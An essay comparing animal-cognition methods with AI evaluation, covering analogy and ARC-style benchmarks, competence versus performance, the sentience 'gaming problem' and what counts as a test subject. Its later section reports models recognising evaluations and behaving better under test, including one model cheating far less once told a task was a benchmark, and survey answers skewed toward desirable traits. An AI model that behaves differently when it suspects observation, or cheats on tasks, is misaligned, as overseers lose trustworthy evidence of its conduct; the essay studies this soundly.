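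Clayton and Dickinson studied western scrub jays, which hide food in many places and come back for it later. The jays avoid looking for perishable food, such as worms, once it has had time to go off. To do this, a jay has to know which places hold food that spoils and how long ago it hid that food, so the birds seem to remember what they hid, where and when. The researchers called this "episodic-like" memory, because the behaviour does not show whether a jay relives the event.

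Because the new definition didn't require a spoken report, researchers could look for the same ability in animals very unlike birds. Cuttlefish also appear to remember what they ate, where and when, although their ancestors and those of jays separated over 550 million years ago. If so, this kind of memory may have evolved twice, in response to similar problems in finding food.

Andrews dislikes the suffix "-like" in "episodic-like memory". Psychologists accept the same behavioural signs in people as evidence of episodic memory without qualification, so the label holds animals to a different standard. Andrews also mentions rat research used in the search for Alzheimer's treatments. If rats do not experience their memories, they are poor models of what is most debilitating about the disease. That is a reason to find out whether rats relive events, but it is not evidence that they do. The suffix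 is useful because it shows which part of the human concept an experiment tested, but it does harm when it stops researchers from comparing that part in people and animals.

There is a similar argument about plants. *Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when disturbed. The ecologist Monica Gagliano dropped the plants repeatedly until they stopped folding, and found that they still folded in response to other disturbances, so they were not simply exhausted. In animals, psychologists call this habituation and usually teach it as a form of learning. Andrews reports that ten journals had rejected Gagliano's paper by 2013, and that Gagliano attributed the rejections to the word "learning". One botanist insisted that the word implies a brain, but under that definition no experiment could find learning in a plant.

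In all these cases researchers started from a human concept and changed it. Andrews argues that the field's technical terms generally began this way, with "affiliative relationship" coming from "friendship" and "aversive" from "fear" and "dislike". Everyday concepts also let researchers group actions that look nothing alike. For example, covering a frightened grin with a hand and going only for food a rival cannot see might both depend on a chimpanzee knowing what others see. De Waal defends "heuristic anthropomorphism", his term for using human experience to generate hypotheses to test.

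Other researchers think the field asks the wrong questions when it starts from human abilities. In 1993 Shettleworth urged colleagues to stop looking for "other species doing things that people do" and to study the problems that matter to animals in nature, an approach that became known as the ecological programme. Bräuer, Uomini and colleagues want researchers to study each species for its own sake, with tasks suited to its senses and way of life. They also want more attention paid to abilities in which animals outperform people, including some kinds of navigation and pattern recognition.

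In *Where Is the Cognizing in Comparative Cognition?*, Mercado doubts that the ecological programme has escaped human categories, because its researchers still divide the mind into memory, attention, perception and thinking. Mercado notes that Aristotle divided it in much the same way, although nobody still explains matter as a mixture of earth, air, fire and water. Lea and Osthaus had concluded that dogs' abilities do not look exceptional beside those of comparable species. Mercado suggests that the tests may be too crude if they cannot tell such distantly related mammals apart. The scores fit either explanation, since two species can get the same result because they are alike or because the test misses how they differ.

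The comparison with Aristotle's physics is weaker than it sounds, because an old category is not necessarily a bad one. Mercado's best evidence is a set of discoveries that theories based on human abilities would not have predicted. In one, bottlenose dolphins performed an echo-recognition task almost without error for more than two weeks, day and night. Researchers needed an artificial task to discover this, which is also a reason not to study only what animals do in nature. But "recognition" is one of the old human concepts, and testing for it revealed an ability that people do not have. The concept does not explain how the dolphins do it.

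## When ability tests overstate or understate an AI system

Tests of reasoning and grammar have right and wrong answers, so a model cannot do well on them merely by describing itself favourably. But its performance can still be a poor guide to its competence, as researchers sometimes found with dogs and apes. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. For example, a student can perform well by cheating without knowing the material, or know it but panic and perform badly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts the distinction to machines by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition does not assume that the system has anything like human knowledge.

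A shortcut in a test makes a pass weaker evidence that a system has the ability, while an unrelated demand makes a failure weaker evidence that it lacks it. Suppose 90% of systems with the ability pass, and a shortcut lets 60% of those without it pass too. A pass is then only 1.5 times as likely from a system with the ability (0.9 / 0.6), but a failure is four times as likely from one without it (0.4 / 0.1). Now suppose the test instead has an unrelated demand, and only 40% of systems with the ability pass, along with 5% of those without it. A pass is then eight times as likely from a system with the ability (0.4 / 0.05), but a failure is only about 1.6 times as likely from one without it (0.95 / 0.6).

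### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 scored above the average of 57 undergraduates on most kinds of these letter-string problems, and concluded that the model had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

GPT-3 might instead have relied on similar puzzles in its training text. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or by replacing the letters with symbols. They showed the new order with every problem. A solver who has grasped the rule "replace the last item with the next one" should be able to apply it in any alphabet.

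The study tested 263 people and three models available by mid-2023: GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, people did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The difference between people and models shrank on harder problems, which could also involve doubled letters or a reversed sequence, because people did badly too.

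Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver fills in the missing number in a three-by-three grid. The blank had always been in the bottom right corner. When they moved it to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could find the blank, giving the right position in all nine checks. In a third task, the solver picks which of two stories is analogous to another story. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 was right on 16 of 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 11 of 18 when it came second. This looks like the response bias that distorts questionnaires.

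Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled alphabets tested something besides analogy. They used an alphabet from *Response* (2023), an earlier critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in which v is followed by g and then m. A solver has to work out positions in this unfamiliar list to see that changing q a h v to q a h m moves the last letter two places. Language models of the time were bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and was about as accurate as people.

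This supports the counting explanation but does not prove it, because code was not the only change. Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually reasoned at length first, which can improve accuracy by itself. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that their models could generally name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. A problem that moves one letter by one place requires little more counting than that, so the explanation works better for two-place problems than for the simplest ones.

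Some wrong answers were also more reasonable than the scoring implied. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and it gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

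The best current models have nearly mastered the task. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 99.17% of the one-place problems and 97.33% of the two-place problems. People solved 51.5% of the two-place problems in the earlier research. GLM-5.3 solved 58.67% and 29.50%, so not all recent models do well on the task.

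We can't tell from these scores whether GPT-4 lacked the ability to reason by analogy or had it but could not count. The scores also come from a single scrambled alphabet that has been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on it. The scoring problem remains too, because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Qwen3.8-27B got only 3% of the two-place problems right when the task was to repair a faulty sequence, but in the earlier study, all ten of GPT-4's errors on that kind of problem followed a valid alternative rule.

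### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also reach the intended answer by an unintended rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced puzzles that are each built around a simple concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that show a change, works out the rule behind it and applies that rule to a new grid. People far outscored the AI systems of 2023.

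By 2025 this was no longer true. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 of these problems. The models received the grids as arrays of digits, the usual format for this type of puzzle, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. When the models could run code, o3 produced the correct grid for 75.6% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who saw the coloured grids.

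The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When their grids were correct, o3 stated the intended rule 72.7% of the time, Gemini 72.4%, Claude 80.3% and people 91.1%. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code number and choose the second smallest. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the digits the researchers happened to use for the colours. With different digits, it could pick another colour.

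The gap between models and people is less certain than these percentages suggest. The 91.1% leaves out the 18.8% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those counted as failures, the human figure would be 74.0%, close to the models'. Many of these people probably understood the rule but did not bother to explain it properly, so the true figure is likely to be higher. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not use the number codes, and nobody has tested whether they would if shown digits.

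Another experiment suggests that the digits matter. Beger and colleagues gave the newer GPT-5.2 harder puzzles from the same family, known as ARC-AGI-1, and replaced each digit with a symbol such as & or @. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on these puzzles has fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. The model may instead find grids of symbols harder to read, in which case the lower score would understate its ability. Lewis and Mitchell's older models did equally well with digits and symbols, which counts against this second explanation, but their grids were much smaller.

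Testing a rule more than once can also expose a lucky success. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only models that anyone can download, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. With one test grid per puzzle, the model would often get credit for a rule it cannot apply reliably.

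However, 23.17% is not as bad as it looks. If every grid were equally hard and errors were random, a model with 63.48% accuracy would get all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles (0.6348¹⁰). Qwen3.5-27B seems to have fully grasped some rules and only partly grasped others. The study compared models only with one another, not with people. A person who made random errors on 27% of grids, the human error rate on the original puzzles, would get all ten right only about 4% of the time. We would need human results on the same puzzles to know whether the model is unusually inconsistent.

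### Ability hidden by wrong answers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces of one or more characters, before processing it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz explain in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* how this can make a model look worse at arithmetic than it is. Common numbers such as 100 are single tokens, while longer numbers are split into several.

Suppose a language model has to add 1234567 and 765433, and splits each number into groups of three digits from the left. The first number becomes 123, 456, 7 and the second becomes 765, 433. The groups do not line up, because the 6 in 456 stands for tens while the last 3 in 433 stands for units. Splitting from the right turns the first number into 1, 234, 567 and leaves the second unchanged. Now the model can add 567 and 433 to get 1,000, carry the one, and go on to the next pair. In a 2024 study that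 Voudouris and colleagues cite, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that splitting numbers from the right greatly improved the performance of language models. The models could do much of the arithmetic, but they made more mistakes when the numbers were presented in the usual way.

The required answer format can have a similar effect. In the ConceptARC study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.2% without code, but Beger and colleagues found that it had written many correct grids with extra brackets or the wrong separators. Accepting these grids raised its score to 72.5%. Most other scores hardly changed, so a strict format can also distort a ranking of models.

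The three models had more trouble when they saw the puzzles as images. With images and the ability to run code, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini produced the correct grid for 5.8% and stated the rule for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the models' abstract reasoning when the puzzles are text and understates it when they are images.

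In a study of grammar, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found knowledge that did not show in models' answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe two ways that they tested it in 2024. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better English sentence. The other was to skip the question and calculate how probable the model considered each sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the score for a whole sentence is

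log P(sentence) = sum of log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. This method often gave better results than asking the model directly. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that several fairly small models had the grammatical competence but did badly when asked to judge the sentences explicitly. Answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill, which those models lacked.

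A higher probability for "child has" could come from how often those two words occur together. Sentences with other clauses nested between the subject and verb are a better test of grammar. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models on these sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the prompt, and the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been given.

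### Two forms of anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers worry a great deal about anthropomorphizing AI and too little about the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias. One form of this bias, "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model that fails a test of an ability must lack that ability. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is assuming that a model that succeeds in a different way from people is not really competent.

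Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of blaming a failed test on a missing ability while ignoring other possible causes. A grammar test, for example, may require the model to judge sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill. The model may also get too little computation. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that could process a problem for more or fewer internal steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With the model and task otherwise unchanged, it favoured "jars" after a few steps and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

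One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. They found that a network could develop a general method for such sums and still fail on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. It did well on new sums only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

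Anyone defending a model could abuse this argument by blaming every failure on an unrelated demand, as researchers sometimes did with chimpanzees. Millière and Rathkopf limit it with two conditions. The demand must reduce performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand and testing again. The second depends on how they define the ability. Millière and Rathkopf think counting positions in a scrambled alphabet meets both conditions. People also have to count, but this hurts their performance less, partly because they can look back at the alphabet.

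The objection to mechanistic chauvinism is that competence depends on how widely a method works. A model with a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no person added that way, whereas a model that looked up sums in an enormous table would not be, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

The unintended rules in the ConceptARC study seem to include both fragile shortcuts and sound methods that people would not think of describing. Choosing a colour by its code number is a poor method, whether or not people use it, because it fails when the code changes. In another example from Beger and colleagues, Gemini had to deal with what was inside or outside a shape. Its rule was to check whether neighbouring empty cells belonged to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues class this rule as a substitute for the concept of containment.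 Yet having an unobstructed path to the edge is close to what being outside a closed shape means on a grid, and the method works for shapes of any size or colour. The study therefore shows that models often reason differently from people, but it is weaker evidence that they reason worse.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider the reply that language models should be judged by human standards, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learn from human text. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If the definition of an ability includes how human brains carry it out, no computer could have that ability and no experiment would be relevant. Such a definition resembles the botanist's argument that plants cannot learn because learning requires a brain.

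### Excuses for people and for machines

Millière and Rathkopf claim that when psychologists test people, they use the distinction between competence and performance to explain both how someone can fail despite having an ability and how someone can pass without it. They claim that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to explain away success. They do not count studies to support this, but some evidence fits. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière notes that people have used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to linguistic theory.

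In their scrambled-alphabet study, Lewis and Mitchell wrote that a solver using robust abstract reasoning should do about equally well on the original and altered problems, and they applied this standard to both people and models. People met it on the simplest problems, but their accuracy, like the models', dropped substantially when the problems combined symbols with one further complication, such as a longer sequence. Lewis and Mitchell still concluded that models often lack the robustness of human analogy-making. That fairly describes the results on the simplest problems, but people's failures on the harder ones played little part in the conclusion.

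Other evidence shows that "almost only" is too strong, at least for researchers who study these questions closely. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts and used the one that gave the models the best results. Mitchell and other researchers also credited o3 and Gemini with understanding puzzles that the models got wrong in picture form. Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Webb and colleagues all looked for competence that a model's failures might hide. The claim may still describe how people read ordinary benchmark scores.

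Treating the same failure differently in an adult and a model can also be reasonable. In the test with a shortcut, a failure is four times as likely from a system that lacks the ability than from one that has it. If the odds were 20 to 1 that an adult had the ability, a failure reduces them to 5 to 1, so the adult probably still has it. If the odds for a new model were even, the same failure makes them 4 to 1 against. The starting odds can differ because we have a lifetime of other evidence about what adults can do and much less about a model released last month. But it would be biased to keep starting from even odds with a model that had shown the same ability in many other ways.

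Psychologists do not judge all humans the same way either. They have doubted babies' successes and made excuses for their failures, as researchers have with animals and language models. In her 2025 lecture, Mitchell describes research on whether babies prefer helpful characters. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all of them then reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the scenes with the helper. When the climber bounced in both scenes, babies chose the two characters equally often. The original team's first author replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have stopped the babies from seeing what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

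### Bringing over the methods

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) call for a comparative science of people, animals and AI systems. When a system fails a test, researchers would vary the task's format and structure to see whether these caused the failure. When it succeeds, they would test other explanations, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. For example, some image-recognition networks are more accurate than people on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy collapses after changes that people can't see, apparently because they rely on superficial features such as textures.

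Mitchell sums up the advice in six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in AI systems, run control experiments to test rival explanations, vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a score, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including their own negative results. She thinks AI researchers do too little of this, partly because AI conference reviewers dismiss replications as "incremental".

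In a paper that Mitchell recommends, Rane and colleagues use transitive inference to apply principles from animal research to language models. Transitive inference is the step from "A beats B" and "B beats C" to "A beats C", and testing for it shows why controls matter. With only three items, a subject can choose A because A has never lost. With five items, A to E, the experimenter can teach the four neighbouring pairs and then test B against D. B and D have each won once and lost once, so the subject cannot answer just by remembering which item always wins. A language model could also have learned the order of the letters from its training text, so a fair test would use invented names.

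### Where better experiments stop

Much of the evidence in these disputes came from better experiments with familiar concepts. These experiments showed that moving a blank cell disrupts GPT-4's performance, that changing brackets and separators can lower a model's score by 12 percentage points, and that a model may assign the right probabilities and still give the wrong answer. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can do a particular kind of task can learn a lot without new concepts, by changing the items, removing unrelated demands and looking at the errors.

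Researchers have to decide which skills an ability includes, because better experiments cannot settle that question. GPT-4's failure in the scrambled alphabet was a failure of analogy if keeping track of positions is part of reasoning by analogy. Otherwise, the test was unfair. The same is true of reading a grid from a picture. For people this seldom matters, because almost any adult who can follow the puzzle can also see the grid. But a model can have one of these abilities and entirely lack the other, so researchers have to choose which one they mean to measure.

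Human concepts may also divide a model's abilities in the wrong places. Mondorf and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had processed each puzzle's examples, and measured how often two puzzles with the same label had more similar activity than two with different labels. Chance would give 50%. At the layer with the clearest pattern, the figure was 73.4% when puzzles were labelled by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% when they were labelled by ConceptARC concept. A model organised this way might recolour objects well but move them badly, whether they were inside a shape or above a line. An average score for "inside and outside" would then hide this more useful difference.

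This is only a possibility so far, because the researchers have not shown that the model uses this organisation to solve the puzzles. Half of the benchmark's 16 concepts are themselves operations, so the two sets of labels overlap, and "recolour" and "move" are ordinary human concepts too. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to begin with categories of human ability, revise them as they learn how models work, and perhaps end with categories that suit machines better. The ConceptARC results support the first revision, from one set of human concepts to another, but explaining them does not yet require concepts that people lack.

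## How AI systems differ from animals as test subjects

Researchers who test language models with methods from animal research have to consider whether the subject has read about the experiment and how many subjects they are testing. Pfungst faced neither question when he tested the horse Clever Hans. The methods rely on facts about animals that do not all hold for models. Some of the differences call only for an extra control or more caution, but at least one seems to need a concept that animal research never had to develop.

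### Tests and answers in the training text

Unlike an animal, a language model may have been trained on published tests and their scoring keys. Sühr and colleagues warn that this leakage and developers' efforts to do well on popular benchmarks would also inflate scores on any new test built in the conventional way, unless its designers control for these effects.

The main worry with an ability test is that a model has memorised the answers, and new items largely deal with that. Sühr and colleagues also mention giving every model the same extra training on the test task before comparing them, so that a high score no longer reflects better preparation.

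These controls help much less with a personality questionnaire, which has no right answers to memorise. A model has learned from its training text how outgoing people describe themselves, so it can respond to a newly written statement as an outgoing person would. Keeping the items secret would stop it from repeating published answers but would not prevent this.

### The gaming problem

The difficulty is greatest when researchers want to know whether a system feels anything. In an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. LaMDA had told Lemoine about "a very deep fear of being turned off". Those words would be evidence of fear if a person said them, but LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human text how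 people describe their fears and which descriptions others believe. Its task was to continue a conversation as a person might, so it could well have produced the same words without feeling anything.

Andrews and Birch describe a "gaming problem" with AI systems. Gaming occurs when a system without feelings uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that is likely to persuade people that it has feelings. The system does not need to intend to deceive.

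Animals cannot game a test in this way. An animal in pain may nurse a wound, give up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes strong enough, or come to prefer a place where it received pain relief. None of these markers is decisive alone, so researchers look for several. Octopuses and crabs do not know what people find convincing, so if they show many of the markers, the best explanation is that they feel pain. UK law now recognises both as sentient.

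*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) explains why adding more markers does not help with a language model. Suppose an animal that feels pain has a 90% chance of showing each marker, an animal that does not has a 30% chance, and the markers are independent. The animal that feels pain is then 27 times as likely to show three markers together (0.9³ / 0.3³), and about 59,000 times as likely to show ten.

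Suppose that half of all AI systems have learned to imitate every marker, whether or not they feel pain, and that the rest behave like the animals. The chance of seeing all three markers is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9³, or 0.86, in a system that feels pain, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3³, or 0.51, in one that does not. The evidence then favours pain by only 1.7 to 1. With ten markers, the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1, because a system that shows all ten is probably an imitator.

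Birch compares this to greenwashing. A company that knows the criteria for being environmentally friendly can meet them all without caring about the environment. A perfect record might even suggest that it doesn't care, because the criteria are imperfect and a company that did care would probably miss a few.

Giving an AI system a body does not solve the problem. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained faces when pressed, so that doctors can practise examining people gently, but the robot only has to register the pressure and produce a programmed expression. Other researchers wanted to test models without relying on their reports about their own feelings, so they adapted an experiment that measured how strong an electric shock had to be before hermit crabs abandoned their shells. But Birch told Scientific American that an AI system of this kind has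 "no behavior, as such, because there is no animal". The model still gives its choices as text, and its training data contain many stories of people giving things up to avoid pain.

Andrews and Birch also imagined a model that, when asked for a soldering iron advertisement, replied that it would rather convince the user of its sentience. In the 2023 essay, they noted that this example would soon be in the training data, so a model repeating it would be little evidence of sentience. In the later book, Birch concedes that it would be weak evidence of sentience if a model kept returning to its feelings, whatever the prompt. But he thinks a hidden instruction would explain this better, as would a goal that talking about feelings might serve, such as keeping users satisfied.

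Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner tried to design a conversational test for consciousness that a model could not game. They reasoned that a conscious being should easily grasp ideas that separate the mind from the body, such as ghosts, reincarnation and body swaps. Schneider proposed "boxing" the system, which means denying it the internet and any literature on consciousness, so that it could not simply repeat what people have written about these ideas. Birch objects that nobody could check an entire training corpus for relevant passages, and that a language model without such a corpus would lose its abilities. Schneider later suggested that an unboxed system could pass if its internal processing also resembled that of a conscious brain. Birch replies that the processing would then be sufficient evidence without the conversation.

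Birch therefore wants researchers to look for markers of sentience in a model's computations instead of its behaviour. This requires a new kind of evidence, but not necessarily a new concept, because researchers would still be asking whether the system feels pain in the ordinary sense.

The argument is weaker against claims about behaviour itself. If an assistant reliably checks a doctor's instructions for mistakes, the hospital benefits from its caution even if the assistant learned it by imitating careful people. The hospital needs to know whether the assistant will behave the same way outside the test, but it doesn't need to infer any feeling behind the behaviour.

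### When a model recognises the test

The horse Clever Hans picked up cues about the right answer from the person asking the question. A language model can detect from the wording that it is being tested, and sometimes what the test is for. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They varied how many items a model saw at once and started a new session for each batch.

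When GPT-4 was given 20 items at a time instead of one, its answers moved towards the desirable end of every trait. On the five-point scale, extraversion rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, which would move an average person past about 88% of the population if scores follow a bell curve.

Salecha and colleagues suggest that the language models they tested adjusted their answers once they recognised a personality test. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking one changed its answers about as much as showing it five items, even when it saw only one question. Paraphrasing the items hardly changed the shift. Reverse-keyed wording reduced the shift to 0.54 standard deviations but did not remove it, so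 a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain it.

As in Fedorinina and colleagues' study, models that saw many items together could also adjust each answer to fit the others, which might explain part of the shift. The experiment with a single question suggests that recognizing the survey matters too, but recognition and bias are only loosely linked. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, the two versions of Claude 3 shifted by 0.29 and 0.62 standard deviations. GPT-3.5, which identified the survey only 45% of the time, shifted by 0.48.

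Answers to single items may not reveal the model's real personality either. GPT-4's score of exactly 3.00 for extraversion may reflect no disposition at all, like the midpoint scores in Meyer and colleagues' study. Researchers may get different profiles from the same model depending on whether they present a whole questionnaire or one item at a time, and neither profile is obviously correct.

These experiments used models that are now old. Today the main concern is that models will behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is Anthropic's published report on the model and its tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The model's responses had often included remarks that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its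 behaviour to be representative of real situations.

A model that makes no such remarks may still recognize that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites figures from the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, based on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The model disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, but it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72%. The two figures may measure different things, since a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Still, a researcher who counted only the remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

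Anthropic now also examines models' internal activity for signs that they recognise a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported that internal signs of recognition were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

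One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the share of attempts with cheating from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the share only from 57% to 53%. The researcher tested a single task over a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

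The experiment does show that researchers need to run the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as a control. If the behaviour changes, they cannot assume that test results will hold in ordinary use. They learn less if it stays the same, because a model that already suspected a test would not react to another hint. They would therefore also need tasks realistic enough not to arouse suspicion. None of this requires a new concept, since psychologists have long had to deal with people who guess what a test is for.

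### What counts as one subject

A study of 84 dogs has 84 subjects, but it is much harder to count the subjects in a study of language models. The subject might be the weights (the file of numbers that training produces), the assistant character that post-training creates, a single conversation, or the whole range of characters that the weights can produce.

Sühr and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as an individual when the test subject is an AI. Many researchers treat each model as an individual, as benchmarks do. Others compare the distribution of one model's answers with that of a human population. Still others, like Serapio-García and colleagues, count each character that a model plays. Sühr and colleagues accept that different purposes may need different choices, but they want researchers to justify the choice instead of making it case by case. Without that justification,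 researchers can't tell which population a test should be calibrated on.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model can answer all the questions consistently, but if the user regenerates the final reveal, it may name another object that fits the same answers, so it seems never to have settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think a model likewise starts with many characters it could play, and the conversation narrows them down. On this account, a personality questionnaire measures whichever character the prompt has brought out.

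In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks which of these things a user is addressing. The weights are a poor candidate because they support many conversations at once, and the opinions expressed in those conversations may be opposite. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one computer can serve many conversations and a single conversation can be handled by several computers in turn. Chalmers leans towards something tied to the individual conversation. He also takes the assistant character more seriously than the role-play account does, since training can give a model stable dispositions that a temporary instruction to play a pirate does not.

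The choice can change the apparent size of a study. Suppose researchers have two models play five characters each, with ten conversations per character. They have 2 subjects if they count models, 10 if they count characters and 100 if they count conversations. If they want to estimate an average for models in general, the conversations are not worth 100 independent subjects, because conversations with the same model tend to be alike. Leaving aside the differences between characters, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

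effective sample size = N / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here N is the total number of conversations (100), n is the number per model (50), and r is the share of the variance that lies between models. If r is 0.03, the share that Zierahn and colleagues found for Big Five scores, the 100 conversations are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 4.

The choice of subject can also change an average. A model might score 4 on extraversion as the default assistant and 2 as a shy character that some users prefer. If 90% of conversations are with the assistant, the average over conversations is 3.8, while the average over the two characters is 3. If only the assistant counts as the subject, the score is 4. All three figures are correct, but a company that wants to know what its users experience needs the first, while a researcher studying the range of characters a model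 can play might want the second.

Animals learn from each trial, so a second test of the same dog differs from the first. A language model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, which removes practice effects. But 100 repetitions could be 100 tests of one subject or one test each of 100 subjects, depending on what counts as the subject.

Extra controls can't settle what counts as the subject in a study of an AI system. Human psychology has some related ideas, such as an actor playing a part, but researchers can also study an actor's life and opinions outside the role. A new concept seems necessary here, or at least an explicit definition of the subject in every study.

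### No common ancestor

Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor six to eight million years ago. When both use tools, we can reasonably suppose they inherited the ability and much of the mechanism behind it. Biologists call this inherited similarity homology. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, species can also resemble each other through convergence, by evolving similar solutions to similar problems. Birds, bats and insects all have wings, but a bat's wing consists of extended fingers and an insect's is an outgrowth of its exoskeleton.

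The philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that convergence in minds is harder to establish than homology because researchers have to show that two species faced the same problem. Whether they did depends on how each species develops and what resources it had, and researchers often know little about either.

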